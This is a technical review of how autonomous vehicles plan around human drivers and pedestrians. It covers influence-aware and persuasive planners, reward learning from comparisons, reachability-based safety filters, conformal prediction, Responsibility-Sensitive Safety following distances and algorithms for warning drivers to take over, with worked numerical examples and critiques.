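Human drivers influence each other at every busy junction, and this can also benefit the person being influenced, as when an autonomous car backs up to let another driver cross. Banning all influence would therefore be odd. Influence is a problem when the planner does not account for the burden it places on the other person, and engineers can include that burden in the planner's calculations.

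Oliveira and colleagues limit how hard the planner may assume the other driver will brake, so that the car doesn't merge by forcing an emergency stop. Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, penalise a plan for any detour or acceleration it forces on nearby traffic. They set two weights by hand, one for the car's own costs and one for everybody else's, and raising the first makes the planner favour the car more. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how much the passenger's time is worth relative to other people's.

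### Nudging to find out who is driving

Some drivers brake for a merging car, while others are looking at their phones. A planner with one fixed reward function can't tell them apart, so Sadigh also gave the car a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each type of driver $\theta$. After each human action, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

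A car can get evidence about whether a driver is attentive by edging towards the next lane and watching whether the driver brakes. If it stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers both carry on as before, so watching them doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose attentive drivers brake 80% of the time when the car edges over, and distracted drivers 20%. If the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, that probability rises to 80% when the driver brakes and falls to 20% otherwise.

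The planner finds such actions by itself if its reward includes the expected information:

$$\lambda\big(H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big) + r_R$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when one type has probability 1. In the example, one nudge lowers it from 1 bit to 0.72. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the car will give up to learn more.

In a second study, eight people drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone. To detect whether they were distracted, the autonomous car nudged into their lane, braked slightly in front of them, or inched forward at an intersection. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers significantly more accurately than a version that only observed them (p < 0.0001). When it classified a driver as distracted, it moved back into its own lane or reversed to make room.

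The same method can also be used to infer what a driver intends. In one simulation, the car slowed and moved over slightly to see whether its neighbour wanted to merge. The neighbour then merged sooner, even though the car's reward had no term for helping.

Probing is dangerous because the car has to get close to a person who may not be paying attention. Sadigh reports that the car's basic reward function sometimes led to dangerously small distances and even collisions in these experiments.

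### Learning a reward from comparisons

The automated car's own reward has to come from somewhere too. Inverse reinforcement learning would copy how its owner drives, but people may want their car to drive differently from the way they do. Sadigh therefore shows people two trajectories, $A$ and $B$, and asks which they prefer. If $\Phi$ denotes a trajectory's total features, the model of the answer is

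$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))\big)}$$

If $A$ is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 73% of the time. Each answer makes some weights $w$ more plausible and others less so.

The algorithm generates every question, including the traffic around the car. It searches for a pair of trajectories for which both answers are about equally likely, given the information so far. Either answer then rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, while a question with a 90% predictable answer usually rules out only a tenth. Because the algorithm creates the scenes, its questions can also cover situations that rarely appear in driving data, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

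In simulation, the method came close to a hidden set of five weights after 200 questions. It did significantly better than asking about random scenes or choosing questions from a fixed list. In a small user study, each person answered ten questions, and users tended to prefer driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. Most users ended up with nearly the same weights, though, so the study doesn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh blames this on the limited features and the simulator.

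### Drivers who misjudge risk

A noisily rational driver makes random mistakes, but chooses the better of two options at least half the time. Real people can make the same mistake consistently. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better option.

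They modelled this with cumulative prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. One of its formulas replaces a probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$, the driver treats a 5% chance as 13%. Before the theory's other adjustments, this raises the expected cost of accelerating from $25 to $67. If the late fee were $40, the driver would stop.

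Across all conditions, the risk-aware model had a log prediction error of −5.7, compared with −3.3 for the noisily rational one (lower is better). The whole advantage came from the condition with a 5% chance of a red light. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the right choice and the two models were about equally accurate.

A second task gave people a choice between a stable cup tower that guaranteed 20 points and an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but most people built the stable one. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 here and the other −1.3. These scores slightly overstate the risk-aware model's advantage, because Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they scored them on, and the risk-aware model has more parameters. In a more convincing test with a real robot arm, ten people finished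 their towers faster when the arm used the risk-aware model, because it reached less often for the cup they wanted.

These studies examined only single decisions. A survey answer about a yellow light is also weak evidence of how hard someone would brake.

### Leaders, followers and persuasion

Other game-theoretic models reduce each driver's intention to a role, either leader or follower. A follower prepares for the worst the other driver might do, which usually means yielding. A leader goes first, assuming that the other driver is a follower. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets the roles change during an encounter. A driver who starts as a leader watches the automated car to estimate its role, and may switch to following if the car seems to be a leader.

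The automated car plans with this in mind. It looks for a trajectory that will convince the driver to yield, but it must also keep at least 7.5 m away with a probability of 98%. He and colleagues simulated 1,000 approaches to an intersection for each setting. When both cars simply followed the role model and the human driver started as a leader, the automated car never crossed first. These are the results with the persuasive planner:

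| Driver's actual chance of switching | Chance assumed by the planner | Automated car crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch made little difference, probably because the driver could reconsider at every time step. A slight underestimate stopped the car from ever crossing first. If the planner's model gives a 5% chance that the driver won't yield, the car can't meet the 98% requirement by going first, so it waits.

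There were no collisions in any setting, but the human driver was simulated by a program that followed the same model of roles as the planner. Nobody could be 98% sure that an unfamiliar human driver would give way. With a realistic estimate, this car would be about as cautious as one that treats drivers as moving obstacles.

### Plans with branches

A car doesn't have to bet on one reaction. Oliveira and colleagues plan a tree of trajectories, with a branch for each decision the other driver might make, and minimise the average cost:

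$$\sum_j P_j\, J_j$$

$J_j$ is the cost of the car's plan if the driver makes decision $j$, and $P_j$ is the probability of that decision. All the branches must begin with the same movements, because the car needs time to recognise what the driver has decided.

At an intersection, when the controller assumed a fixed 50% chance that the human driver would stop, the car slowed down to prepare for both outcomes. The team then replaced the fixed odds with a formula that other researchers had fitted to the choices of 30 experienced drivers in a simulator. In this formula, the probabilities depend on how both cars are moving, so the car can change them. The car now sped up to signal that it was going first, which raised the predicted chance that the driver would stop to 85.6%. In the other 14.4% of cases, where the driver didn't stop, the car had to manoeuvre more abruptly.

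Branching helps most when the driver's decision is uncertain but will soon become clear. In a simulated merge with three possible driver types, the branching planner could merge ahead of a driver who slowed down and behind one who didn't. A planner that prepared only for the worst case always merged behind.

### Predictors trained on traffic data

Large neural networks now predict traffic more accurately than hand-written reward functions, without explicitly modelling why drivers act as they do. Many can also predict how other drivers will respond to a given plan. However, a planner that improves its plan through repeated revisions would have to rerun the network for each revision, which takes too long.

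Chen and colleagues run the prediction network once, without giving it a plan for the car. Their optimiser then adjusts the trajectories of the car and its neighbours together, with a penalty for moving a neighbour away from its predicted path. They compared this method with two other planners on 50 simulated scenes based on Boston traffic. One treated the predictions as fixed, and the other ran the network separately for each of a limited set of plans.

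| Planner | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall score | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.05 s |
| Fixed predictions | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 s |
| Network consulted for each plan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 s |

Surprisingly, the planner that treated drivers as moving obstacles made the most progress and had the most collisions. Chen and colleagues suspect that in dense traffic the predicted paths sometimes left the planner with no safe plan, and that it overreacted when the predictions were poor. Ignoring drivers' reactions can therefore make a car unsafe as well as overly cautious.

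The weakness of this approach is its training data. A recording shows what a driver did when the car next to them stayed in its lane, but not what the same driver would have done if that car had moved over. Chen and colleagues say such counterfactual data is generally unavailable, so nothing in the network's training ensures that the jointly optimised reactions match real ones.

### Drivers who learn how the car behaves

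A simulator can supply some of the missing data, because the experimenters control the automated car. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed 50 New York drivers who met three kinds of automated car at a virtual intersection. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. Instead of assuming that people maximise a reward, the team fitted a linear formula for the driver's acceleration:

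$$u_H = w_H \cdot x_H + w_A \cdot x_A + b$$

The variables $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the two cars' positions over a three-second window that ends half a second before the present, to allow for reaction time.

The team fitted 31 versions, one for each combination of situation, car type and crossing order that had enough data. All had a mean squared error below 1, out of a possible 4. That is easy to achieve, since a formula that always predicted no acceleration or braking would also score 1 or less. The differences between the car types are more informative. In one situation where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the yielding and human-like cars came close, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded because it was soon out of the way. In another, where nobody clearly had right of way, drivers set off earlier when the automated car was the yielding type.

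A serious objection to this approach is that people will change their behaviour once they know how the car behaves. The study shows that reactions depend on the type of car, so a model fitted around one car may be wrong for another. It didn't test whether drivers change after many encounters with the same car, but they have good reason to. If a car always backs off when the other driver refuses to brake, drivers who notice this will stop braking for it.

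In the earlier speed example, suppose the automated car pulls in at 16 m/s ahead of a driver who prefers 20 m/s. With $k = 1$, the planner predicts that the driver will slow to 18 m/s. If drivers have learned that the car will get out of their way, $k$ might fall to 0.25. The driver would then slow only to 19.2 m/s, and the gap would close 60% faster than predicted.

Updating the model during each encounter, as the nudging car does, can detect such a change. But every update also changes how the car drives, which gives people something new to adapt to. The simplified game can't represent this, because the human driver in it responds to the car's plan and never tries to influence that plan. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well against an adversary, and a driver who has learned that the car always gives way is a mild adversary.

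## What keeps the system safe when people do not behave as the model predicts?

No controller can guarantee safety whatever people do, because a determined driver can hit a correctly driven car. Every guarantee therefore assumes some limit on people's behaviour. Engineers can take that limit from the estimated error of a learned model, from physics, from recordings of real people or from traffic rules.

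### Searching for the driver who breaks the plan

The interaction-aware planner predicts a driver's reaction from a learned reward function, $R_H$. Sadigh asks how wrong that function can be before the car's plan allows a collision. Let $R_H^\dagger$ be the driver's true reward, which nobody knows, and suppose it always stays within $\delta$ of the learned one:

$$\big|R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H) - R_H^\dagger(x_0,u_R,u_H)\big| < \delta \quad \text{for all } x_0, u_R, u_H$$

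The car has already chosen its plan, $u_R^*$, assuming that the driver follows the learned reward. The search then looks for the human actions worst for the car among those that would be optimal under some true reward within the bound.

Trying every possible reward function would be hopeless, but Sadigh proves that a search over actions is enough. Let $R^*$ be the highest learned reward the driver could get in response to the plan. The actions to search are exactly those with

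$$R_H(x_0,u_R^*,u_H) > R^* - 2\delta$$

For the first direction of the proof, suppose an action is optimal under some true reward within the bound. It then earns at least as much true reward as the action the planner predicted. Switching from true to learned reward changes each of those two values by less than $\delta$, so the action's learned reward is less than $2\delta$ below that of the predicted action.

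Conversely, if an action falls short by less than $2\delta$, some reward within the bound makes it the best one available. This reward is slightly less than $\delta$ above the learned reward at that action, and below it by the same amount everywhere else. A driver with this reward would want one exact sequence of movements and nothing close to it. The search is cautious because it includes such drivers, who probably don't exist.

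In the earlier example, a car pulls in at 16 m/s ahead of a driver who prefers 20 m/s. With a weight of $k = 1$ on matching speeds, the model predicts that the driver will slow to 18 m/s. Any other speed $u_H$ lowers the driver's learned reward by $2(u_H - 18)^2$, so the search covers every speed within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of 18 m/s, or 17 to 19 m/s when $\delta = 1$. The search includes the driver who has learned that the car gives way, and who slows only to 19.2 m/s, once $\delta$ exceeds 1.44.

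Sadigh ran the search on two simulated scenarios. A collision became possible at $\delta = 0.11$ when the automated car changed lanes, and at $\delta = 0.025$ when it crossed an intersection. Sadigh suspects that the optimiser sometimes got stuck in local optima in the intersection scenario, so an even smaller error might cause a collision there.

To find a realistic value of $\delta$, Sadigh asked for 100 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Suppose the learned reward is 0.2 higher for trajectory B than for A, but the person prefers A. The model's errors on the two trajectories must then differ by more than 0.2. Each answer gives such an inequality, and an algorithm finds the distribution of errors that makes the answers most likely. This gave an estimate of $\delta = 0.1$, which is below the threshold for the lane change but four times the threshold for the intersection.

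The lane change passed by only 0.01, and confidence in the estimate is low. The dissertation gives a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", but it defines ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence, which would make the confidence 26%. Sadigh more likely meant 74%, which still leaves about one comparison in four outside the bound. The proof also requires the bound to hold for all actions at once, while a percentile covers only a random pair of trajectories. And Sadigh acknowledges that the trajectory a person prefers in a comparison may not be the one they would drive.

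### Planning for everything a person could do

A planner can avoid learned models of people by assuming only physical limits on how other road users move. It computes their reachable sets and finds a path that stays outside those sets.

These sets grow quickly. If a driver in the next lane can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², they could be 2 m to the side after one second and 8 m after two. A car that avoids every such position can't plan to drive alongside anyone for even two seconds. In a crowd, every route soon conflicts with something a person might do, which leads to the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues associate this problem with the early years of robots navigating among people.

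Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, explain that much of this caution comes from ignoring the robot's ability to react later. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it in 25 m. If the rear car commits to holding its speed for three seconds, it covers 60 m and needs a gap of 35 m. Committing for five seconds raises that to 75 m. But if it can respond immediately by braking at 6 m/s², it stops in 33.3 m and needs a gap of only 8.3 m. This last calculation applies the idea of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the human's actions as the disturbance.

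### Reachability inside an interactive planner

Leung and colleagues added this calculation to a car whose planner used a probabilistic model of the other driver. They computed in advance which relative positions and motions of the two cars left no escape, and stored the results in a table. The car's controller checked the table 100 times a second while following the planner's path.

Near the edge of the safe set, more than one action usually keeps an escape possible. Leung and colleagues' controller picks whichever of these best follows the plan, rather than switching to the best avoidance manoeuvre. This matters for interaction, because a planner may need to edge towards another car to signal the car's next move, and a filter that swerved away would obscure that signal.

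In tests, the controller ran on a full-size car with electronically controlled steering. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as they might where traffic joins and leaves a highway. The automated car avoided collisions even when the other car behaved dangerously or tried to cause a crash. The controller was safer than one that only followed the planned path, and smoother than a switching controller with similar safety.

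*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), an earlier version of the work, describes a case in which the human-driven car swerved directly into the automated car's path. The automated car moved aside fairly smoothly and still completed the lane swap. With the switching controller, it swerved more violently off the road.

These tests involved only one other car. With vehicles on all sides, there may be no state from which the car can avoid a collision whatever the others do, and computing a Hamilton-Jacobi solution on a grid is infeasible with that many variables anyway. The 2018 paper concedes that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

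### Predictions that widen when they fail

A person who is walking normally towards a door doesn't need as much space as someone who has just turned round for no apparent reason. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot's caution depend on how well its model has been predicting the person. They use the noisily rational model with a coefficient, $\beta$, that multiplies the value $Q_H$ of each action:

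$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(x_H,u_H)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q_H(x_H,\tilde u)}}$$

Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. When $\beta$ is high, the predictions cluster around the best route to the assumed goal, and when it is near zero, they spread out in all directions. After each step the person takes, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about $\beta$.

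Suppose a step towards the goal is worth one unit more than a sidestep, and the robot initially considers $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$ equally likely. The probability of a sidestep is about 1 in 22,000 if $\beta = 10$ and 49% if $\beta = 0.05$. A single sidestep therefore raises the probability of $\beta = 0.05$ from 50% to 99.99%, and the predictions spread out immediately. A direct step would have lowered it only to 34%. The method gradually discounts old observations so that one surprise does not make the robot cautious for ever.

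The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It also allows for the worst-case distance between the robot and its planned path, which comes from a separate reachability calculation.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. In one scenario, the people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The adaptive robot kept farther away from them than robots with a fixed high or low $\beta$, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to an unexpected destination, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one reached its goal several seconds sooner.

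The predictions widen only after the person has done something surprising, so the robot can still be unprepared for the first surprising step. The 1% limit is also less strict than it sounds, because the method treats the risk at the most dangerous moment on a path as the risk of the whole path. A path with five independent moments of 0.9% risk each would have a total risk of 4.4%, but the planner would accept it. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method is optimistic but argue that frequent replanning reduces the problem.

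A worst-case guarantee would have been impossible here. The quadcopter could fly at only 0.25 m/s in each direction and the people walked at about 1 m/s, so anyone who wanted to catch it could have. The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot, which was automatically true of recorded walks.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Fisac and colleagues' 1% is a probability within their model of people. Conformal prediction gives a probability that doesn't depend on having the right model. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it as follows:

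1. Train any predictor, such as a neural network, on recordings of people moving.
2. Run it on $K$ new recordings and measure the distance between each predicted position and the actual one.
3. Sort these errors and take the $p$-th smallest as the radius $C$, where $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ and $\delta$ is now the permitted failure probability.
4. Draw a circle of radius $C$ around each new prediction, and plan a path that stays outside it.

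With 99 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is the 95th smallest error. If a new person comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the radius is at least 95%. This holds however accurate the predictor is, but a poor predictor will have very large circles.

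Lindemann and colleagues cover a whole path by dividing the failure probability among its time steps. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.25%. This takes at least 399 recordings, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite radius. If the robot replans at every step and can always find a plan, only the circles for the next step have to be right.

In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test recordings stayed inside all their circles, well above the guaranteed 95%. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. For practical reasons, this experiment relaxed the safety constraint slightly and used the smallest of several computed radii, so it tested the approach successfully but did not exactly demonstrate the theorem.

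### When the plan changes what people do

The theorem assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people move. Lindemann and colleagues say this is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. The pedestrians in their tests appear to have followed prerecorded paths, which would make the assumption exactly true there.

Suppose engineers record pedestrians at a crossing where the car always waits, and 95% of them stay within half a metre of the prediction. Using that radius, the planner finds gaps that the car can drive through. When the car starts driving through them, some pedestrians hurry, stop or step back, so the prediction errors come from a different distribution and the 95% no longer applies. New recordings don't solve the problem, because they produce a new radius and therefore a new plan, to which people may react differently again. The persuasive planner of He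 and colleagues is designed to change the other driver's intention, so it necessarily violates the assumption that the errors keep the same distribution.

One response is to recalibrate repeatedly, though the process may not settle. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes a method that deploys the controller, records how the others react, computes a new radius, moves part of the way towards it and repeats. The paper proves that this converges if a change in the radius always causes a smaller change in the next one, and tests the method on simulated vehicles that avoid one another. In the table, a miss means that a vehicle was outside its predicted region.

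| Vehicles and method | Target for misses | Misses | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, recalibrated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, recalibrated with a retrained predictor | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, recalibrated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated with a retrained predictor | 10% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

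The one-time calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes leaving them deadlocked, and far too optimistic with three. It would be hard to know in advance which error to expect. Recalibration alone slightly missed its target with three vehicles, and Binny and Dixit report that the regions began to change again in further rounds. The guarantee applies to the final controller if the process converges, so it doesn't protect anyone who meets the car during the earlier rounds.

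Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, make every round safe by adding a margin for people's reactions to the next plan:

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|$$

Here $q_j$ is the radius measured under the current plan $\pi_j$, and $r_{j+1}$ is the radius used to make the next one. The constant $\beta_T$ limits how far people's paths can shift for a given change in the car's actions. The new plan depends on the new radius, so the inequality has $r_{j+1}$ on both sides. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve it with a second constant, $\kappa$, which limits how many metres people's paths can shift for each metre that the radius changes. If the measured radius is no larger than the current one, the solution is

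$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}$$

Suppose the car starts with a cautious radius of 2 m, people turn out to stay within 0.8 m, and $\kappa = 0.5$. The next radius is 1.2 m, because this 0.8 m reduction could make people shift by up to 0.4 m, which is added to the measured 0.8 m.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian stayed inside the region predicted by this method in at least about 90% of runs, as intended, while the region's radius shrank to about 0.78 m. With one-time calibration, the share fell almost to zero. Recalibrating without the extra margin also failed in the early rounds but recovered later. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so leaving the region doesn't necessarily mean a collision. In a second simulation with six quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other quadcopters had also learned to avoid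 collisions.

The method needs a starting radius that is already safe and a known limit on people's reactions. The second requirement is harder to meet because a tiny change in the car's speed can decide whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits. Within a few seconds, the two choices lead to positions several metres apart, so $\beta_T$ would have to be very large. The convergence proof also requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. In the quadcopter simulation $\kappa$ was 0.6, but the radius still shrank from 8 m to about 1 m.

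A robot can also simulate people's reactions to each plan before it moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses such simulations to recompute the regions each time the robot refines its plan. This avoids the long warm-up that adaptive methods need when they learn from live encounters, but the regions are only as reliable as the simulation of people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that a simulator may predict one driving policy's crash rate perfectly and still be wrong about the next, if the new policy sometimes confuses human drivers by doing something strange and the simulator doesn't model their confusion.

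People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car's plan. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a robust form of conformal prediction to changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and how road users affect one another.

### Following distance under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers rely on rules as well as predictions. They pass oncoming traffic at a combined speed of 100 km/h or more, with only a painted line in between, because they assume oncoming drivers will stay on their own side. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns such assumptions into formulas. It is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

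The best-known formula gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It is the condition that Prebet and colleagues proved for their highway car, written in a different form:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The rear car has speed $v_r$ and the front car $v_f$. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start.

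Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 40.4 \text{ m}$$

This is almost exactly the two-second gap that many drivers learn. With a response time of one second, the distance rises to 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also uses KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rule don't collide in the direction of travel. The proof came with monitors that check whether simulated cars still behave as the model assumes.

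The distance is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than the limit $b_{\max}$. If it brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 43.2 m. With a gap of only 40.4 m, the rear car will, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at 17 km/h. If the front car hits a wall and stops almost instantly, the rear car needs about 65 m. Choosing $b_{\max}$ therefore means deciding which events the car should be prepared for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

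### Checking each plan against what the law allows

Online set-based verification uses legal assumptions to compute the reachable sets of other road users. Christian Pek and colleagues presented a version for city traffic in 2020. Their system predicts every movement that other road users could make without breaking traffic rules, and checks the car's next planned movement and a fallback manoeuvre against all of them. It is a predictive safety filter whose disturbance bound comes from traffic law.

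Traffic rules make the sets much smaller. The driver in the next lane could physically be in front of the car within two seconds, but isn't allowed to cut in dangerously, so the set can exclude that movement. The car can then drive alongside without freezing. Leung and colleagues' objection still partly applies, since the sets grow with time even under the rules, and the car has to repeat the check frequently. A sensible version would also stop relying on a rule for any driver who has visibly broken it.

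### Not causing a crash is different from not crashing

RSS and set-based verification are both meant to show that the automated car won't cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* illustrates the difference with a car surrounded by traffic, which can't avoid a collision if one of the other cars drives into it. If every car followed the RSS rules, there would be no accidents, according to the paper, but human drivers may not follow them.

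Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s when another driver, at the same speed, cuts in 15 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The automated car responds after half a second and brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s². It needs 43.3 m to stop but has only 40 m, so it hits the other car at about 23 km/h. Under the RSS rules the other driver caused the crash, so the proof about the automated car is still correct even though its passengers were in a crash.

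A car could avoid this crash as well only by leaving enough room for anyone to cut in and brake, and other drivers would keep filling the space. RSS takes a middle position, in which the car must also compensate for "reasonable" mistakes by others. The formulas can't determine which mistakes are reasonable, and the paper leaves the parameter values to discussions with regulators.

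## How should control be shared with the person using the system?

Control can be shared through handover or correction. In a handover, an automatic controller drives and prompts the person to take over when it reaches its limits. In correction, the person drives and a safety filter changes actions that would lead to a failure. The evidence for correction is stronger, because a handover protects people only if the person responds in time.

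### Choosing when to warn the driver

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a level of automation at which the car drives itself but the driver must be available to take over, with "sufficiently comfortable transition time". Sadigh turns this into a design with three parts: an automatic controller, the driver, and an advisory controller that decides when to ask the driver to take over. The design has to meet four criteria:

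1. Monitoring: the decision to warn depends only on what the system has already observed, not on predictions.
2. Minimally intervening: the system asks for help as rarely and as briefly as it can, according to a cost that the designer sets.
3. Prescient: the warning comes at least $T$ time steps before any unsafe state, where $T$ is the time the driver needs to respond.
4. Conditionally correct: the automatic controller is safe until the warning and for $T-1$ steps after it.

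Engineers first write the requirement in temporal logic, as guarantees that the car must meet if other traffic obeys certain assumptions. If some controller can always meet the guarantees, the car doesn't need a driver. If none can, an algorithm computes a counterstrategy, which lists the moves other traffic could make to force a violation.

These moves form a graph in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a move by other traffic together with the car's response. A path ends in failure when the car has no permitted action left, or when traffic can trap it in a loop where it never does something it must eventually do. The algorithm shrinks each loop to a single node.

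A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the start to failure. The automatic controller is safe as long as traffic makes none of the moves in the cut, and the advisory controller warns the driver as soon as traffic makes one. To choose among the possible cuts, Sadigh gives each move a weight:

$$w = \frac{p\, l}{c}$$

Here $l$ is the number of steps to the nearest failure before the move, $c$ is the number of legal moves open to traffic at that point, and $p$ is a penalty the designer chooses. An early warning has a larger weight because the driver has to drive for longer. A move has a smaller weight when traffic has many legal moves, because each is less likely if traffic picks at random. A move straight into failure has a weight of 1.

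The algorithm removes every situation fewer than $T$ steps from failure and then finds the minimum cut, the cut with the smallest total weight.

### A small example

Suppose an encounter with a lorry in the next lane can lead to the car's view being blocked in two ways. It passes through situation A or B, then through C and D. Every other move ends the encounter harmlessly, and $p$ is 0.1.

| Move | Steps from failure, $l$ | Legal moves, $c$ | Weight |
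|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Start to B | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| A to C | 3 | 6 | 0.05 |
| B to C | 3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| C to D | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| D to failure | 1 | – | 1 |

The minimum cut depends on how much notice the driver needs:

| $T$ | Moves that trigger a warning | Total weight | Encounters with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to D | 0.10 | 8% |
| 2 | A to C, start to B | 0.15 | 29% |
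| 3 | Start to A, start to B | 0.20 | 50% |

With $T = 4$, no warning comes early enough, so the driver would have to be in control from the start. Earlier warnings also produce more false alarms, because most encounters that trigger them would have ended harmlessly.

The minimum cut doesn't necessarily produce the fewest warnings. For $T = 2$, warning at both moves into C would affect only 17% of encounters, but the two moves have a total weight of 0.20. The formula includes the probability of a move once traffic is in a position to make it, but not the probability that traffic gets there.

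The algorithm as written also seems to overlook some dangerous moves. After removing the situations close to failure, it looks only for paths that end where no moves remain. If a situation has one move into the removed region and another that stays outside it, the cut can miss the move into the region. A sound version has to treat every situation with a move into that region as a possible end point.

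In an example that involved no real drivers, Sadigh applied the algorithm to a simple model of a car that must keep the car ahead in sight while a third car can block its view. For $T = 1$, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should trigger a warning.

### Repairing an impossible requirement

Sometimes no controller exists because the designer has asked for too much. Sadigh's dissertation describes a way to find the conflict and suggest a repair when the requirements are written in signal temporal logic. The method translates the requirements and the car's dynamics into inequalities covering the next few seconds. If these have no solution, a solver isolates a conflicting group that would become compatible if any one inequality were removed.

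The method traces this group back to the parts of the formula that produced it. It then gives each of those inequalities some slack, $s_i$, and looks for the smallest total that removes the conflict:

$$\min \sum_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x,u) \le s_i, \quad s_i \ge 0$$

The method adds no slack to the dynamics, because the designer can't change the physics. If the problem still has no solution, the method searches for another conflict and repeats the process.

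In one example, two cars approach an intersection. They must never both be inside a small box at its centre, and the automated car's acceleration must stay between 1.5 and 2.5. The car can't satisfy both requirements. One repair lowers the minimum acceleration to 0.68, so the car can hang back. Another shrinks the forbidden box by moving one edge by 0.26 and another by 0.07.

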